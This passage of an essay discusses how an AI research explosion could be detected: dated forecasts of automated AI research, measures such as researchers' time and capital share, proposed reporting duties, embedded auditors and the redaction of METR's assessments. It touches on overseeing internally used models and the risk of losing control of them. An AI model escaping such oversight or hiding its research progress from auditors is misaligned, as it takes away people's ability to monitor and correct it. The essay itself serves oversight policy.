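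People inside an AI company could probably detect an explosion sooner than outsiders, because they can measure the compute multiplier of each new training method as soon as they have tested it, without waiting for a finished model's benchmark scores. Monthly figures would be noisy, but there would be many more of them.

Shrinking doubling times would not show how much longer the acceleration would last. They also would not reveal an explosion driven by chip production, in which AI speeds up the growth of compute by helping to make chips. And they would not rule out the expanding pie, since progress might keep accelerating while people moved from one kind of essential work to another.

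### Forecasts with dates

People who expect rapid automation have given dates that are easy to check. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with research plausibly near full automation by the end of that year. OpenAI's target date for its automated researcher is March 2028, and Clark's forecast extends to the end of 2028. One doctoral student in the Field interviews expected AI to find a much more efficient way to pretrain models by autumn 2027.

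Sceptics give fewer dates because they mostly predict that certain things will not happen. Narayanan and Kapoor's test is whether companies deploy strong AGI within a decade. An early deployment could prove them wrong, but confirming their prediction would take the full decade. By the end of 2028, however, the two camps' expectations should differ enough to test. If people still choose the research directions at every frontier company, Todd's extrapolation will have been wrong, and Clark's forecast will look doubtful. If people no longer choose them at one or more of these companies, it will be hard to maintain that research always needs people.

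Recent surprises have mostly been toward faster progress. Mowshowitz puts the acceleration that METR found several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, and Cotra thinks it points to much earlier dates than most outside researchers have projected. But in 2025 *AI 2027* had moved its own dates later, so one year of surprises is a weak reason for everyone to forecast earlier dates.

All of these dates are for automation. An explosion would also require research to pay back enough to keep accelerating.

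### Who would see the signs

The staff of the company where an explosion began would be the first to see it, and they might have reasons to keep quiet. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to use models capable of AI research only internally, and a fifth expected companies to release them. The most common reason given for keeping the models internal was that a release would help competitors. The next was that chips are scarce, and chips serving customers can't be used for research. Others thought companies would need the revenue too badly to hold a model back.

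Two of the measures proposed in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, from the research organisation GovAI, would help to tell the four models apart. One is how researchers divide their time. This would test for an expanding pie, and could also show whether the Amdahl's law model holds, in which case people would spend more and more of their time on the same few tasks.

The other measure is the share of R&D spending that goes to capital, mostly chips, instead of people. It should approach 100% if people stop doing the research entirely. If a few tasks that still need people limit progress, those who can do them may be paid very well, which would keep the share lower. But the share could rise under any of the models because companies are buying so many chips for other reasons, so researchers' time is probably the better guide.

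In September 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed that governments consider making companies report such information to them and to outside auditors. Their list has three parts:

- To judge how likely an explosion is, companies would report how far compute, data, slow training runs and hard tasks limit progress. They would also divide their R&D spending between people, chips for experiments and chips that run AI researchers.
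- To detect the start of one, they would report the share of research contributions that come from AI, and how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient.
- To assess the risk of losing control, they would report how they decide to widen the internal use of a model, how they oversee it in important research decisions, and any incidents.

The first two parts contain most of the information needed to test whether doubling times are shrinking. Companies would also have to report often on how fast their research staff and compute were growing. METR published its conclusions about the models of 15 July on 5 November, nearly four months later. At today's pace, software efficiency takes more than four months to double. In Chan and colleagues' model, it would double more than four times in the four months before progress passed ten times its old pace, so a report published after the same delay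 would describe software less than a sixteenth as efficient as what the company was using by then.

This is the best argument for another of their proposals, to place independent auditors or supervisors inside some AI companies. They compare this to how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks. An auditor who saw the figures every week would not have to wait for a report. Alternatively, governments could require outside evaluators to test a model before its developer began using it internally, though that would delay the research.

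Companies object that this information is valuable to their rivals, and Anthropic redacted METR's assessment for this reason. The concern is serious, because leaked details about how to accelerate research could start the race that the reports were meant to warn of. Confidential reports to a government office would reduce the risk, but an office that held every company's secrets would be an attractive target for spies.

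Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse badly designed rules to slow down every company except one it favoured. They want stronger duties only for companies at the frontier of automated research, or above some level of ability, but do not say where to draw that line. One researcher in the Field interviews said it would be "a nightmare" to verify that companies were respecting fixed limits on automation, and others feared that enforcement would need unjustifiable surveillance. Reporting is a lighter burden, and almost all participants, including many who opposed red lines, favoured some form of transparency.

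Auditors are useful only if they can publish what they find. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expected different terms in future. METR had firmer rights in its later assessment of research speed, though Anthropic still decided how much evidence the public saw. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

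Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as saying that it will accept embedded evaluators even if its rivals do not, but will take other steps to slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. He also reads it as making recursive self-improvement the core of Anthropic's business plan and warning that the company will lose to its competitors without it. An evaluator who reported shrinking doubling times would therefore be telling Anthropic that its plan was working. Chan and colleagues want governments to decide beforehand how to respond at that point, for example by preparing limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, or ways to pause particular research in a data centre.
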